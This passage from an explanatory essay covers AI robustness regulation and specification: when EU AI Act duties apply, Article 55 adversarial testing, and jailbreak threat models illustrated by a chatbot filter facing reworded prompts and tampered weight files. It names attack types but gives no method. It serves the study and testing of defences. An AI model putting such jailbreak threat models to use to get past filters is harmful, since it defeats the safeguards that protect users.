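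Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

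A general chatbot with a filter isn't a high-risk system merely because some people send it harmful requests. Since August 2025, however, Article 55 of the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. In the filter example, the testing concerns the adversary's prompts, and the cybersecurity helps keep people from stealing or altering the weight file.

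### Could one specification replace all three?

A person harmed by a dangerous answer has no reason to care whether a rewording, a new population or a corrupted file led to it. On this view, developers should drop the three notions and specify what the system must never do, or how rarely it may do it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, partly takes this view. It counts adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would tolerate bounded losses, for instance if someone could always trick a system into giving away 10 per cent more in a trade.

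A filter that lets everything through is pointwise robust, but it would fail a specification about harmful help. Such a specification also accounts for the combined effect of several layers of protection. If the filter misses one harmful request in a hundred and the model answers one in ten of those it receives, the system fails on one in a thousand, although neither layer is that reliable alone. The developer can work on whichever layer is easier to improve, and need not certify that the filter's decision is constant over a ball or box that corresponds to no real attack.

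But the specification defines only what counts as failure. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaks by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The criterion alone doesn't determine a failure rate. Suppose the company promises that its system will give harmful help in response to at most one request in a million. The filter described above stays within this limit for ordinary users, but exceeds it if one language becomes more common or if an adversary can try a thousand rewordings of each request. We can't say whether the system meets the specification until someone states which of these changes it must withstand, and that means saying which of the three senses of robustness apply.

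A single worst-case requirement over all inputs, populations and parameters would still need a separate limit on each kind of change, because no system would meet it without limits. It would also be harder to verify, as Wurm's result on networks with variable weights indicates.

The methods have also stayed separate in practice. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has parts on perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks, and develops different algorithms for each. This division differs from the three senses used here, because a jailbreak, like a perturbation, is a change to the input. Robey also proposes a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

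A single specification therefore replaces the "failure" row of the table well but the other rows poorly. For the filter, the company could define harmful help once and attach three limits to it. The system would have to fail fewer than ten times a day for any mix of the languages it serves. Testers with a stated amount of money and expert time would have to find no universal jailbreak. The servers would have to reject any weight file the company had not tested and approved.
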